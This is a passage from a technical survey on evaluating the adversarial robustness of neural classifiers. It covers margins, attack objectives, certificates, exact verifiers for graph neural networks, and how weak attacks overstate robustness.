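Their results also include a case where average margin and robust accuracy rank two networks in opposite orders. On handwritten digits, a convolutional network with ordinary training had an average distance margin of 1.01, and one trained to have a small Lipschitz constant had 1.34. Under PGD with a Euclidean radius of 2, the first had 87.5 percent robust accuracy and the second only 27.0 percent. But if 87.5 percent of the digits had distance margins above 2, the first network's average would have to be about 1.75 or more. Either the distance estimates were much too low or PGD missed many adversarial examples, so this reversal is weak evidence about how well average margins track robust accuracy.

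### When the logit margin tracks distance

The distance margin is infeasible to compute, so it would be convenient to use the logit margin, which is easy to compute, in its place. Ngnawé and colleagues call a model margin-consistent if the two margins rank all inputs in the same order. They prove that margin consistency is necessary and sufficient for a threshold on the logit margin to separate robust from non-robust inputs at any radius.

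The proof has two cases. If inputs have the same order by logit margin as by distance to the boundary, a threshold equal to the logit margin of the non-robust input farthest from the boundary separates non-robust inputs from robust ones. If the orders differ, some input is closer to the boundary than another but has a larger logit margin. At a radius between their two distances, only the closer input is non-robust, but any threshold high enough to flag it also flags the other.

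To see how consistent real models are, Ngnawé et al. tested 32 adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100. They estimated the distance margins of 10,000 test images with FAB, an attack that searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. They computed Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of image pairs that the two margins put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The correlation was between 0.68 and 0.85 for 30 of the networks, which means the margins put roughly 84 to 93 percent of pairs in the same order. Correlations for five ImageNet networks were similar, from 0.63 to 0.78.

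The other two networks had correlations of only 0.28 and 0.43, even though both were trained with methods designed to enlarge the distance margin. One of them had the third-highest robust accuracy of the 19 CIFAR-10 networks, so a model can be comparatively robust without being margin-consistent. In these two networks, a threshold that caught 95 percent of the non-robust images also flagged about 83 percent of the robust ones, compared with 13 percent in the best CIFAR-10 network.

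A small Lipschitz constant does not ensure consistency either. It prevents an input near the boundary from having a large logit margin, but an input far from the boundary can still have a small one. Ngnawé et al. suspect that consistency arises when the network's internal layers preserve distances, up to a constant factor, in the directions that lead to the boundary.

Once an evaluator has checked an adversarially trained network's consistency, their result justifies using logit margins to rank inputs within that network, but not to compare networks, whose thresholds differed by a factor of nine. The check relies on an attack to estimate the distances, and Ngnawé and his co-authors left for later work whether someone could craft inputs with misleadingly large logit margins. *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity* (2026) has since applied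 the idea to microscope images of lung tumours. It still restricts the method to robustly trained models, because in a brittle model nearly every input is close to the boundary and the distance margin barely distinguishes one input from another.

### Why attacks minimise the margin

The margin is also a useful quantity for an attack to minimise. An alternative is to maximise the cross-entropy, −ln pₜ, which is the usual training loss for classifiers. With two classes, the cross-entropy equals ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the logit margin, so raising it is the same as lowering m. With three or more classes, a change that raises the cross-entropy can also raise the margin.

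*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which an attack that maximises cross-entropy fails even though a successful perturbation exists. In the ten-class case, one perturbation leaves the true class with a probability of 0.11, one rival with 0.09 and the other eight with 0.10 each. A second perturbation gives the true class 0.49 and one rival 0.51. The cross-entropy is 2.21 for the first and 0.71 for the second, so the attack selects the first, which the classifier still labels correctly. The probability margins are 0.01 and −0.02, so an attack that minimises the margin selects the second and succeeds.

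Robey and his co-authors prove that if the smallest margin in the perturbation set is negative, the point where it occurs is an adversarial example, and if it is positive, the set contains none. The theorem applies to the true minimum, which a practical search may not reach. Their attack, BETA, runs a separate search for each wrong class to reduce the true class's lead over it, then keeps the best result. Nettack also minimises a margin, the difference in log-probabilities on its simplified model, which equals the logit margin because the softmax denominators cancel.

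Croce and Hein measured how much the attack's goal matters by running the same improved version of PGD on 43 image classifiers trained to withstand small changes to every pixel. Average robust accuracy was 54.0 percent when the attack maximised cross-entropy, 49.5 percent when it minimised the logit margin and 48.5 percent when it minimised their scale-free ratio. The models were the same, so the difference of 5.5 points came entirely from the attack. One cause is that the gradient of cross-entropy almost vanishes for very confident predictions. The choice of goal made little difference for models trained against perturbations of limited Euclidean length.

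### The tanh margin for global attacks on graphs

A global attack has to divide a limited number of edge changes among many nodes, and then even the logit margin is a poor goal. Suppose an attack can either push an already misclassified node from a logit margin of −1 to −3, or push a correctly classified node from 0.2 to −0.2. With two classes, the gains are:

| Quantity | Node already wrong | Node still correct |
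|---|---|---|
| Rise in cross-entropy | 1.74 | 0.20 |
| Fall in logit margin | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Fall in tanh(m) | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| New errors | 0 | 1 |

An attack that maximizes the sum of cross-entropies or logit margins over all nodes can spend its changes on nodes that are already misclassified, which does not lower accuracy. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) observed this in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* on PubMed, a citation network of 19,717 papers. When allowed to change 1 percent of the edges, an attack based on cross-entropy spent many of its changes on papers that the classifier already had wrong. On large graphs, they often saw the loss rise while accuracy stayed the same.

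Ignoring nodes once they are misclassified does not fully solve the problem. One widely used loss, adapted from Carlini and Wagner, does this but gives all the remaining nodes equal weight, so in the worst case an attack could use all its edge changes on confident predictions without flipping any. Geisler and his co-authors also tried averaging the cross-entropy over only the correctly classified nodes, which more than tripled the strength of a greedy attack but barely helped PGD. They suggest that nodes that had just crossed the boundary stopped counting towards the loss, so PGD moved their edge changes to other nodes and they became correctly classified again.

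Their solution is to minimise tanh(m), summed over the nodes. Its slope is 1 at the boundary, 0.42 at a margin of ±1, and 0.01 at a margin of ±3. The attack therefore concentrates on nodes near the boundary, keeps pushing them until they are well across, and gains almost nothing from nodes far from it on either side. The researchers report that their new losses easily doubled the strength of attacks on common datasets.

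*Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) uses the logit margin for local attacks and usually the tanh margin or the probability margin for global ones. The probability margin can replace the tanh margin because it flattens out in the same way. With two classes, it equals tanh(m/2), where m is the logit margin. Both still depend on the scale of the logits. If a model's logits were ten times as large, a node with a logit margin of 0.3 would have a margin of 3, and the attack would give almost no weight to a prediction that was close to flipping.

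## Why both measures overstate robustness

A better objective helps an attack find more adversarial examples, but for most models no practical search is certain to find them all. If an evaluator relies on the attack, every miss makes the model look more robust than it is. Two identities, one for the success rate and one for the margin, give the size of this error.

### Success rate and attack power

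Suppose a classifier labels n test inputs correctly, and k of those predictions are non-robust, meaning that their perturbation sets contain at least one adversarial example. An attack flips s predictions. Each of these must be among the k non-robust ones, because the attack has just produced an adversarial example for it. It follows that s/n = (k/n) × (s/k), or in words

attack success rate = non-robust share × attack power.

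Attack power is the share of non-robust predictions for which the attack finds an adversarial example. It cannot exceed 100 percent, so the attack success rate cannot exceed the share of predictions that are non-robust.

The evaluator measures the left side of the identity and usually knows neither factor on the right. A success rate of 20 percent is consistent with every row of this table:

| Robust share | Non-robust share | Attack power |
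|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 100% |
| 60% | 40% | 50% |
| 20% | 80% | 25% |
| 0% | 100% | 20% |

The first model withstands every allowed perturbation on four out of five inputs, while the last model does so on none. Testing more inputs would estimate the 20 percent more precisely but would not help distinguish the rows.

Comparisons between models have the same problem. If a defence lowers the success rate from 40 to 20 percent, it may have halved the non-robust share or halved the attack's power. Using the same attack both times does not show which happened, because an attack can be powerful against one model and weak against another.

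In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) call this error "obscurity". They define a model's adversarial risk as its average loss when each input is replaced by the member of its perturbation set with the highest loss. The average loss under an actual attack is no higher than this, and the difference is the model's obscurity to that attack. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, obscurity is the share of test inputs on which the attack misses an adversarial example that exists. They note that a weak attack always errs by making the risk look too low, whereas in ordinary testing the average loss on a random test set is an unbiased estimate of the true average.

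The overstatement can also be very large. One re-examined defence cleans up images before classifying them. On ImageNet, with a radius of 2/255 per pixel, its accuracy was 75 percent under the original kind of evaluation and 0 percent under a stronger attack, so none of its correct predictions were robust. The attack in the original evaluation left 75 of every 100 images correctly classified, and at most 100 were correct before it. Its power, the share of non-robust predictions it managed to change, was therefore at most 25 percent.

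### The attacked margin and the search gap

The worst-case margin m\*(x) is the smallest classification margin anywhere in the perturbation set. An attack returns some member x′ of that set, whose margin may be higher. The difference is the search gap, which is never negative:

m(x′) = m\*(x) + search gap.

Subtracting both sides from the original margin m(x) gives the drop:

measured drop = true worst drop − search gap.

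The measured drop can therefore equal the true worst drop but never exceed it. Averaging over many inputs does not remove the error, because there are no overestimates to cancel the underestimates.

For the linear classifier with 10,000 inputs, the measured drop in margin can be much smaller than the true drop. If the rival class has a fixed score of zero, the classifier's margin equals its score of 0.5. FGSM lowers the margin to −0.5, which is the worst case, so its search gap is zero. A random perturbation that lowers the margin to 0.49 has a search gap of 0.99, and the measured drop of 0.01 is 1 percent of the true drop.

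An attack flips a non-robust prediction only if its search gap is smaller than the absolute value of the worst-case margin. If the worst-case margin is −3, a search with a gap of 2 ends at −1 and succeeds. If the worst-case margin is −0.1, even a search with a gap of 0.2 ends at 0.1 and fails.

A weak defence can therefore greatly reduce the success rate. Suppose it raises the worst-case margin of every input from −3 to −0.1, while the attack's search gap stays at 0.2. The success rate falls from 100 percent to zero, even though every prediction is still non-robust.

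### When the identities hold

The first identity holds only if every success is valid. An attack that goes outside the perturbation set or changes the correct label can be counted as a success against a robust prediction, so the success rate may exceed the share of non-robust predictions. Gosch and his co-authors used artificial graphs to show how large this error can be. A judge that wrongly counts a language model's answers as successes also inflates the success rate.

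Predictions also have to be deterministic. Some defences alter the input at random before classifying it, so the same input can receive different labels on different runs. Suppose such a classifier errs 5 percent of the time on every version of an image, including the original. An attack that tries 100 versions and stops at the first error will succeed with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4 percent, even though the classifier is no more likely to err on any of those versions than on the original. Before measuring such a classifier's robustness, an evaluator has to decide what error probability counts as a failure.

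Both identities concern only the inputs that the evaluator tested, so conclusions about other inputs still need an allowance for sampling error.

For a global attack, the non-robust share has to be defined as the largest share of predictions that a single shared perturbation could flip. In the earlier example with two nodes, both predictions are non-robust, but no single edge flips both.

### Bounding the worst-case margin from below

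An attack gives an upper bound on the worst-case margin, since the minimum cannot be higher than a value the attack has reached. A certificate usually computes a lower bound. If the lower bound is positive, so is the worst-case margin, and the prediction is robust.

Computing a lower limit on a minimum is often easier than computing the minimum itself. A method called relaxation does this by minimising over a larger set of possibilities that is easier to search. Adding possibilities can lower the minimum but never raise it, just as the lowest temperature in a country cannot be higher than the lowest in its capital.

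Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks*, used relaxation to produce the first certificates for graph convolutional networks. In their setting, each node has yes-or-no attributes, such as whether a particular word appears in a paper. The perturbation set limits the total number of attribute changes across a node and its neighbourhood, as well as the number at each node. The minimisation is hard because attributes are either on or off and the network contains ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise.

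The researchers relaxed both parts. They let each attribute take any value between 0 and 1. For a ReLU unit whose input z could lie anywhere from a negative number R to a positive number S, they allowed any output h that satisfies

h ≥ 0,  h ≥ z,  h ≤ S(z − R)/(S − R).

On a plot of output against input, these conditions enclose a triangle that contains the true ReLU curve. Units whose input cannot change sign need no relaxation. The relaxed problem is a linear program, a kind of minimisation that computers solve efficiently. Zügner and Günnemann also proved that it always has an optimal solution in which every attribute is 0 or 1. Relaxing the attributes therefore does not loosen the lower limit, and any slack comes from the triangles.

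A toy network shows where the slack comes from. Let u be the change to a single input, anywhere from −1 to 1, and let the margin be

m(u) = 0.6 − ReLU(u) + 2 · ReLU(u − 0.5).

The margin is 0.6 without a perturbation, falls to its worst-case value of 0.1 at u = 0.5 and then rises again, so the prediction is robust. But at u = 0.5, the triangle relaxation of the first ReLU unit allows outputs up to 0.75, although the true output is 0.5. The relaxed minimum is therefore 0.6 − 0.75 = −0.15. This is a valid lower bound on the margin, but because it is negative, it can't rule out a change of label. If the constant were 0.8 instead of 0.6, the lower bound would be 0.05, which would certify the prediction.

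Some lower limits that researchers present are unproven. In *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Siedel, Gupta and Morozov (2024) tried to find upper and lower limits on the distance from each image to its nearest adversarial example. Attacks gave them a guaranteed upper limit. For the lower limit they used the CLEVER score, which samples the classifier's slopes around the image to estimate the steepest one. They warn that this is a statistical estimate without a guarantee, and report that it performed worse than they expected.

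### Robust, non-robust or unknown

Running an attack and a certificate on the same prediction brackets its worst-case margin:

certificate's lower limit ≤ worst-case margin ≤ margin the attack reached.

Günnemann distinguishes three verdicts. A prediction is robust if the lower limit on the margin is positive, non-robust if the attack found an adversarial example, and unknown otherwise. In the toy network, a perfect attack would reduce the margin only to 0.1 and the certificate would give a lower limit of −0.15, so the verdict would be unknown even though the prediction is robust.

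Suppose an evaluator tests 100 correct predictions, and the attack breaks 35, the certificate proves 40 robust, and 25 remain unknown. The unknown predictions could all be non-robust, all be robust or anything in between:

| Quantity | If all 25 are non-robust | If all 25 are robust |
|---|---|---|
| Robust predictions | 40 | 65 |
| Non-robust predictions | 60 | 35 |
| Attack power | 35/60 = 58% | 35/35 = 100% |

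The robust share therefore lies between 40 and 65 percent. An evaluator who ran only the attack would report a success rate of 35 percent, and readers would take the remaining 65 percent as robust, which is the top of that range. For judging the worst case, Günnemann recommends treating every unknown prediction as non-robust, which gives the bottom of the range, 40 percent.

Accuracy can be bounded in the same way. If the 100 correct predictions came from a test set of 125 inputs, accuracy after the attack is 65/125, or 52 percent. Certified accuracy, which counts only predictions that are both correct and certified, is 40/125, or 32 percent. The true robust accuracy lies between these two figures. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) notes that the upper figure depends on when it was measured, since someone may later invent a better attack.

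### What the unknown share measures

Each of the 25 unknown predictions is either robust or non-robust, and is unknown only because the attack and the certificate solve their problems imperfectly. Günnemann therefore regards the unknown share as information about the algorithms, not as a clear indication of the model's robustness.

Better algorithms can narrow the range for the robust share without any change to the model. If a second attack broke 10 of the 25 unresolved predictions, the range would narrow to between 40 and 55 percent. The evaluator would also learn that the first attack's power was at most 78 percent, because it had found only 35 of at least 45 non-robust predictions.

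A certificate can improve in the same way. In the toy network, the evaluator could split the range of u at zero and bound each half separately. The first ReLU unit outputs zero throughout the lower half and u throughout the upper half, so the evaluator no longer needs a triangle for it. The lower limits become 0.6 and 0.1. Both are positive, so the verdict changes from unknown to robust.

The model still affects how many predictions are unknown, because some models are easier to analyse than others. Zügner and Günnemann used this by training networks with a penalty that applies whenever the certificate's lower limit for a node falls below a chosen threshold. Solving the linear program at every training step would be slow, so they use its dual, a related maximisation problem in which any permitted solution gives a valid lower limit. The penalty needs no correct labels, so the method can also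 train on unlabelled nodes. They report that it increased robustness by a factor of four in some cases, with little effect on accuracy.

Günnemann's chapter plots the three verdicts for a standard and a robustly trained network on the CiteSeer citation network, as the number of altered attributes increases. After robust training, the attack succeeded on fewer nodes and the certificate held for more. The drop in successful attacks, taken alone, could mean that the attack had become less effective. The certificate rules out that explanation for the newly certified nodes, but some of them may already have been robust and only become easier to certify.

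An evaluator can prove that one model is more robust than another only if the ranges for their robust shares do not overlap. If the model with 35 broken and 40 certified predictions were the standard one, its robust share could be as high as 65 percent. A robustly trained model would have to certify more than 65 percent of the same predictions for the evaluator to be sure it was more robust.

### Certificates also measure themselves

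A certificate has a power of its own, namely the share of robust predictions that it manages to prove robust:

certified share = robust share × certificate power.

In the worked example, between 40 and 65 predictions were robust and the certificate proved 40 of them, so its power was between 62 and 100 percent. A low certified share can mean a fragile model or a weak certificate. A valid certificate never calls a non-robust prediction robust, so the certified share can only understate robustness, but ranking models by it can still be misleading.

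Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and outputs the most common label. If a noisy copy receives that label with probability p above one half, the smoothed classifier keeps the label under every perturbation of Euclidean length up to σ · Φ⁻¹(p), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The evaluator estimates p from a sample, so this guarantee holds only with a stated confidence. It also does not cover the original classifier.

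*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) certifies language models that label network traffic, using 200 noisy copies of each input and 99.9 percent confidence. Even if all 200 copies receive the same label, the evaluator can conclude only that p is at least 96.6 percent. With σ = 0.25, this limits the certified radius to 0.46. If 10,000 copies all agreed, the radius for the same smoothed classifier would be 0.80.

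Li found that adding noise only to the traffic features an attacker can control, instead of to every feature, raised certified accuracy by up to 72 percentage points with the same training recipe. Part of that gap is a real difference between classifiers, because changing the smoothing noise changes the classifier.

For global attacks, certifying each prediction separately is needlessly pessimistic because it assumes the attacker can choose a different perturbation for each node. Günnemann describes a certificate that accounts for all nodes sharing one perturbation. It can increase the number of certified predictions by orders of magnitude, but it cannot handle added edges.

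### Exact verification

An exact verifier removes the unknown verdict by running until it either finds an adversarial example or proves that none exists. On the predictions it finishes, it finds an adversarial example whenever one exists and certifies every prediction that is robust. Two exact verifiers for graph neural networks appeared in 2025.

*Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska, 2025) presented GNNev, a verifier that builds a system of constraints from the perturbation set, the network and the condition that some rival class scores at least as high as the predicted one. A commercial solver then searches for a solution, which would be an adversarial example. GNNev starts with only the network's last layer and adds the earlier layers one at a time. If a partial system has no solution, neither does the full system, so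 GNNev can stop early and declare the prediction robust.

The tests used three-layer networks with 32 units in each hidden layer and a limit of 300 seconds per prediction. One comparison covered only whether an attacker who deleted edges could make one particular rival class win. GNNev determined this for all 2,708 papers in the citation network Cora at each of five radii (1, 2, 5, 10 and 50 edges), in an average of 5 to 8 seconds.

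Graph classification was harder to verify. On ENZYMES, a set of 600 biochemical graphs with about 33 nodes each, GNNev finished all 600 at a radius of one edge but only 152 at a radius of five. At a radius of 50 it finished 544, of which only two were robust, probably because adversarial examples were so common that the solver soon found one.

*Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (Lu, Tan and Benedikt, 2025) replaces the general-purpose solver with a search called RobLight. It starts by treating every edge that the attacker may alter as undecided, and quickly computes upper and lower limits for the network's outputs. If these limits are enough to determine whether the prediction is robust, the search stops. Otherwise, RobLight picks an undecided edge and examines the cases with and without it separately. This is the same idea as splitting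 the range of u in the toy network. The number of cases can double with every edge, but in practice the limits eliminate most of them.

RobLight could handle networks with four layers of 32 units. On Cora, the researchers checked every paper four times, allowing up to 1, 2, 5 or 10 deleted edges, for a total of 10,832 tasks. With networks that sum the attributes of neighbouring nodes, RobLight finished 10,826 tasks and GNNev finished 8,122. On the tasks each finished, RobLight averaged 0.22 seconds and GNNev averaged 23 seconds.

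Lu and his co-authors also computed how many deletions each prediction could withstand. Their results give an almost complete set of verdicts for the same kind of network at a radius of five deleted edges:

| Verdict | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | 1,457 | 53.8% |
| Non-robust | 1,234 | 45.6% |
| Unknown (time ran out) | 17 | 0.6% |

For 580 papers, deleting a single edge was enough to change the label. This count covers all the papers, including those the network misclassified from the start, because the verifier checks whether the network's original label can change. An evaluator who ran an ordinary deletion attack on this network could compute the attack's power almost exactly.

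The perturbation sets in these experiments were much smaller than those in many attack studies. RobLight's tests on citation networks allowed only deletions, and the average paper in Cora has two incoming links to delete. GNNev can also handle added edges, but the evaluator has to list the candidates in advance. In the tests on individual nodes, the list contained one randomly chosen new link for each node, out of thousands of possible links. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the computation needed rises quickly as the list grows, and note that RobLight is faster than GNNev but cannot handle changes to attributes. Lu and colleagues knew of no exact results for networks with more than four layers of 32 units.

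### Why exact answers are generally intractable

Deciding whether an adversarial example exists is NP-complete, both for ordinary deep networks and for graph neural networks. A method that was fast on every instance could therefore also be used to solve thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

Lu and his co-authors prove that finding a successful attack on a graph is NP-hard, using a reduction from the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list of positive integers add up to a target t. They build a graph in which one node has a neighbour for each number and one more neighbour with the value −t. The attacker may delete any of the edges to these neighbours but must leave at least one. A two-layer network adds up the values of the remaining neighbours and changes the node's label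 only if the total is zero.

If the numbers are 3, 5, 8 and 12 and the target is 20, deleting the edges to 3 and 5 leaves 8 + 12 − 20 = 0, and the label flips. In general, an adversarial example exists exactly when some of the numbers add up to the target, so verifying the network's robustness means solving the subset-sum problem. The network is tiny and stays the same however long the list is, so the difficulty comes from the number of ways to combine the deletions.

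The result also limits attacks, because a fast attack that was guaranteed to find an adversarial example if one existed would settle the same question. Such an attack is therefore unlikely to exist for these models in general. However, NP-completeness concerns the hardest instances, and RobLight settled most of its tasks in under a second. Some models also have enough structure for an exact and efficient method. Günnemann gives the example of graph networks that spread information by PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages. If the perturbation set limits only the number of edge changes at each node, the worst-case margin can be computed exactly in time polynomial in the size of the graph. This guarantee no longer holds if the total number of changes is also limited.

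## How the results change with the strength of the attack

An evaluator can strengthen an attack by enlarging the radius or by improving the search, and both usually raise the success rate. A larger radius tests the model against bigger changes, which can lower the worst-case margin itself. More steps, more restarts or a better objective leave the worst-case margin unchanged but shrink the search gap, so the measured success rate gets closer to the rate a perfect search would find at the same radius.

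### A larger radius or a better search

Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, measured the effect of the radius on three small networks that classify greyscale pictures of clothing. Every test used PGD with 20 steps and three restarts, so only the radius varied:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, radius 0.1 | Robust accuracy, radius 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
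| On attacks at radius 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| On attacks at radius 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

The two adversarially trained networks are 2 points apart at the smaller radius and 60 points apart at the larger one. These results are consistent, because a network can withstand changes of 0.1 and fail at 0.2.

Durgule also recorded the average loss at each step of attacks at radius 0.1. The curves for the two adversarially trained networks looked alike and ended at 0.388 and 0.440, as one would expect, since the networks were about equally robust at that radius. Durgule concludes from these curves that average loss is a poor guide to robustness, but the 60-point difference between the networks was measured at radius 0.2.

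Search effort has several components, and increasing one of them may have little effect. The 2025 study *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* attacked models that make predictions from tables of data, varying the radius and the number of iterations separately. The radius had a drastic effect on robust accuracy. Extra gradient iterations hardly mattered for conventional models but mattered more for models pretrained on many tables. Extra iterations of an evolutionary search mattered mainly on one dataset and for ensembles of decision trees, which have no gradient to follow.

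The size of the steps matters as well as their number. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), a study of classifiers for network security, PGD with ten steps was weaker than FGSM, the one-step attack it is supposed to improve on. The researchers then tried five step sizes from 0.005 to 0.10. PGD grew stronger with longer steps and overtook FGSM at about 0.05. Ten steps of 0.01 can move a feature by at most 0.1, and by less if any step reverses direction, while FGSM moves it by the full radius in one step.

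### Large margins and vanishing gradients

Some searches fail because the computer cannot calculate a useful gradient. In *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, Lee and Chandrakasan (2020) identified three causes of misleading failures. Earlier work had found similar problems mostly in defences that disrupted gradients, but Lee and Chandrakasan also found them in ordinary networks.

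The first cause is a large logit margin. With two classes, the slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logit margin m has the size

1 / (1 + eᵐ).

The total probability of the wrong classes is about 0.0007 at a margin of 7.2 and about 0.000000007 at a margin of 18.73. In exact arithmetic, such small values would not matter to FGSM or PGD, which use only the sign of each entry in the gradient. But the usual 32-bit number format keeps about seven significant digits, so a probability of 0.999999993 for the true class rounds to 1. The loss then becomes zero, and so does some or all of the gradient, depending on how the software calculates it. This leaves the attack with no direction to follow, or with a wrong one.

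The two margins in this calculation are averages from an experiment in which Lee and Chandrakasan trained a small network on CIFAR-10 without any penalty on large weights and attacked it with FGSM at a radius of 8/255. The average logit margin was 7.20 for images on which the attack succeeded and 18.73 for those on which it failed. The average gradient was about 60 times as large in the first group. Many images in the second group had a loss below 10⁻⁸.

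The researchers changed the attack's objective to test whether these failures reflected real robustness or only large logits. The new objective was to raise the probability of the runner-up class instead of lowering that of the true class. In the two-class case, the slope of the new loss equals the probability of the true class, so it is close to 1 where the old loss's slope is close to 0. With the new loss, robust accuracy fell from 14.04 to 3.08 percent at the same radius.

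The same network also did worse against an attacker with less information. Lee and Chandrakasan computed FGSM perturbations on a substitute network, which had the same architecture and initial weights but was trained separately, and applied them to the original. The original network correctly classified 13.22 percent of the images under this black-box attack, compared with 14.04 percent under the white-box version. The difference is small, but a perfect white-box search could never do worse than a black-box attack, because a white-box attacker can try the same perturbations. The white-box attack must therefore have missed some adversarial examples.

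Another remedy is to divide all the logits by a constant. Croce and Hein ran 100 steps of PGD on a CIFAR-10 network whose gradient was zero for almost every pixel value, and the attack was ineffective. When they divided the logits by a suitable constant, the same attack at the same radius gave a much more accurate estimate of the network's robustness.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, derive the best constant. They divide the logits by the current gap between the two highest, multiply them by a number t, and choose t at every step to maximize the gradient relative to the rounding error. With two classes, the best t satisfies t = 1 + e⁻ᵗ and is about 1.28. For the margin of 18.73, this rescaling raises the slope from 0.000000007 to about 0.015.

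### Switches that mislead the gradient

The second cause is that ReLU units and max pooling act like switches. A ReLU unit with an input of −0.1 outputs zero and contributes nothing to the gradient. If the perturbation raises its input to 0.3, the unit starts to affect the scores, an effect that the gradient at the starting point does not include. Max pooling passes on only the largest value in each small window of its input, so a perturbation that makes another value the largest also changes which parts of the network affect the scores.

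In their small CIFAR-10 network, Lee and Chandrakasan found that an FGSM perturbation with a radius of 8/255 switched 7.7 percent of the ReLU units and 20.6 percent of the pooling windows. As a remedy, they borrowed a technique devised to break particular defences. The attack runs the real network forwards but computes the gradient as if each switch were a smooth curve.

This correction usually lowered robust accuracy by about one percentage point or less. The main exception was FGSM on a large network for reading house numbers, where accuracy fell from 49.7 to 39.7 percent. The correction affects one-step attacks more because a long step flips more switches. PGD recomputes the gradient after each short step, so it accounts for most of these changes.

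The table shows robust accuracy at a radius of 4/255 before and after correcting for both large margins and switches. WRN and VGG are standard designs for image networks.

| Data and network | FGSM before | FGSM after | PGD before | PGD after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small | 19.50% | 8.74% | 2.55% | 1.67% |
| CIFAR-10, small with batch normalisation | 28.66% | 6.89% | 6.26% | 0.07% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28 | 21.90% | 5.94% | 0.02% | 0% |
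| House numbers, WRN-28 | 49.74% | 34.30% | 4.06% | 3.69% |
| TinyImageNet, VGG-11 | 11.32% | 7.44% | 7.94% | 4.22% |
| TinyImageNet, WRN-50 | 19.78% | 2.88% | 2.02% | 0.36% |

The corrected attacks had several attempts at each image because the researchers tried the corrections one after another on the images that had survived so far. They gave plain PGD the same number of attempts from random starting points, so the comparison is fair for PGD. Plain FGSM has no random element and would produce the same perturbation each time, so part of its large drop comes from combining several attacks.

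Even with the corrections, the attack missed some adversarial examples. For one network that classifies handwritten digits, an exact verifier had established a robust accuracy of 52.40 percent at a radius of 0.4. Plain PGD gave 54.96 percent and the corrected attack gave 54.09 percent, which closes about a third of the gap between plain PGD and the exact value.

### Models that need more steps

The third cause is running the attack for too few steps. Lee and Chandrakasan compared two WRN-28 networks on CIFAR-10, one with ordinary training and one with an increasingly heavy penalty on large weights. They used PGD with a Euclidean radius of 0.5 and had already corrected for the other two causes. After five steps, robust accuracy was 0.12 percent for the ordinary network and 7.11 percent for the penalised one. An evaluator who stopped there might recommend the penalty as a simple defence. After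 100 steps, the apparent advantage had disappeared, and the penalised network's accuracy was below 0.1 percent.

The penalised network was no more robust, but it took longer to attack, partly because of where the attack started. PGD works better from points where the gradient changes quickly, so the researchers used two gradient computations to find such a point and three for the attack itself. With the same total of five computations, robust accuracy fell from 7.11 percent to 4.82 percent with one method of choosing the starting point and to 3.60 percent with another.

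### When the ranking of models changes

A weak search can still rank models correctly if it is about equally effective against all of them, as it sometimes is. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares image models that use standard attention with ones that use a newer variant. Adding random restarts to PGD raised the success rates against both kinds, but the variant remained more vulnerable.

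In other cases an attack's power differs greatly between models. Yu and his co-authors attacked 15 CIFAR-10 networks at a radius of 8/255 with 100 steps of PGD, changing only the loss. A ResNet-18 trained by a method called neural level sets had the highest robust accuracy under cross-entropy, at 79.12 percent, 11 points ahead of the next network, but the lowest under the rescaled loss, at 40.12 percent. Changing the loss lowered the other 14 networks' robust accuracy by only 0.6 to 3.2 points, so an evaluator could not have predicted the fifteenth network's drop from their results.

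Even the rescaled loss left one network overrated. AutoAttack, with at least 4,900 iterations, lowered its robust accuracy from 47.05 to 39.76 percent.

Lee and Chandrakasan found that weak attacks can also distort conclusions about network design. Several studies had suggested that wider networks, with more units per layer, are more robust. Under plain PGD at a Euclidean radius of 1, the widest of their small networks was 10.14 points more accurate than the narrowest. After the corrections, the difference was 0.41 points. The wide networks had larger logit margins, which made their gradients vanish more often.

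Removing the less important weights from a trained network seemed to lower robust accuracy by more than 25 points if the network had trained without a penalty on large weights, and to raise it by 3.5 points if it had trained with one. Under the corrected attacks, the loss was less than 1 point and the gain was less than 0.4, so removing weights made almost no difference to robustness.

In the same study, the corrections reversed the ranking of two training methods. Under FGSM, a network trained with a limit on the size of each weight matrix had a robust accuracy of 31.5 percent, against 24.9 percent for one trained with a penalty on steep gradients. After the corrections, the figures were 9.9 and 23.2 percent. The two networks were already in the correct order under plain PGD, at 7.5 and 12.8 percent, so an evaluator could have avoided this mistake by taking more than one step.

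### Slack, shortfall and drift

Running a long attack on every model takes a lot of computation, so it would help to know which models seem more robust under a short attack than they really are. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* ("budget" means search effort), Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to identify these models from the margins that a short attack already produces.

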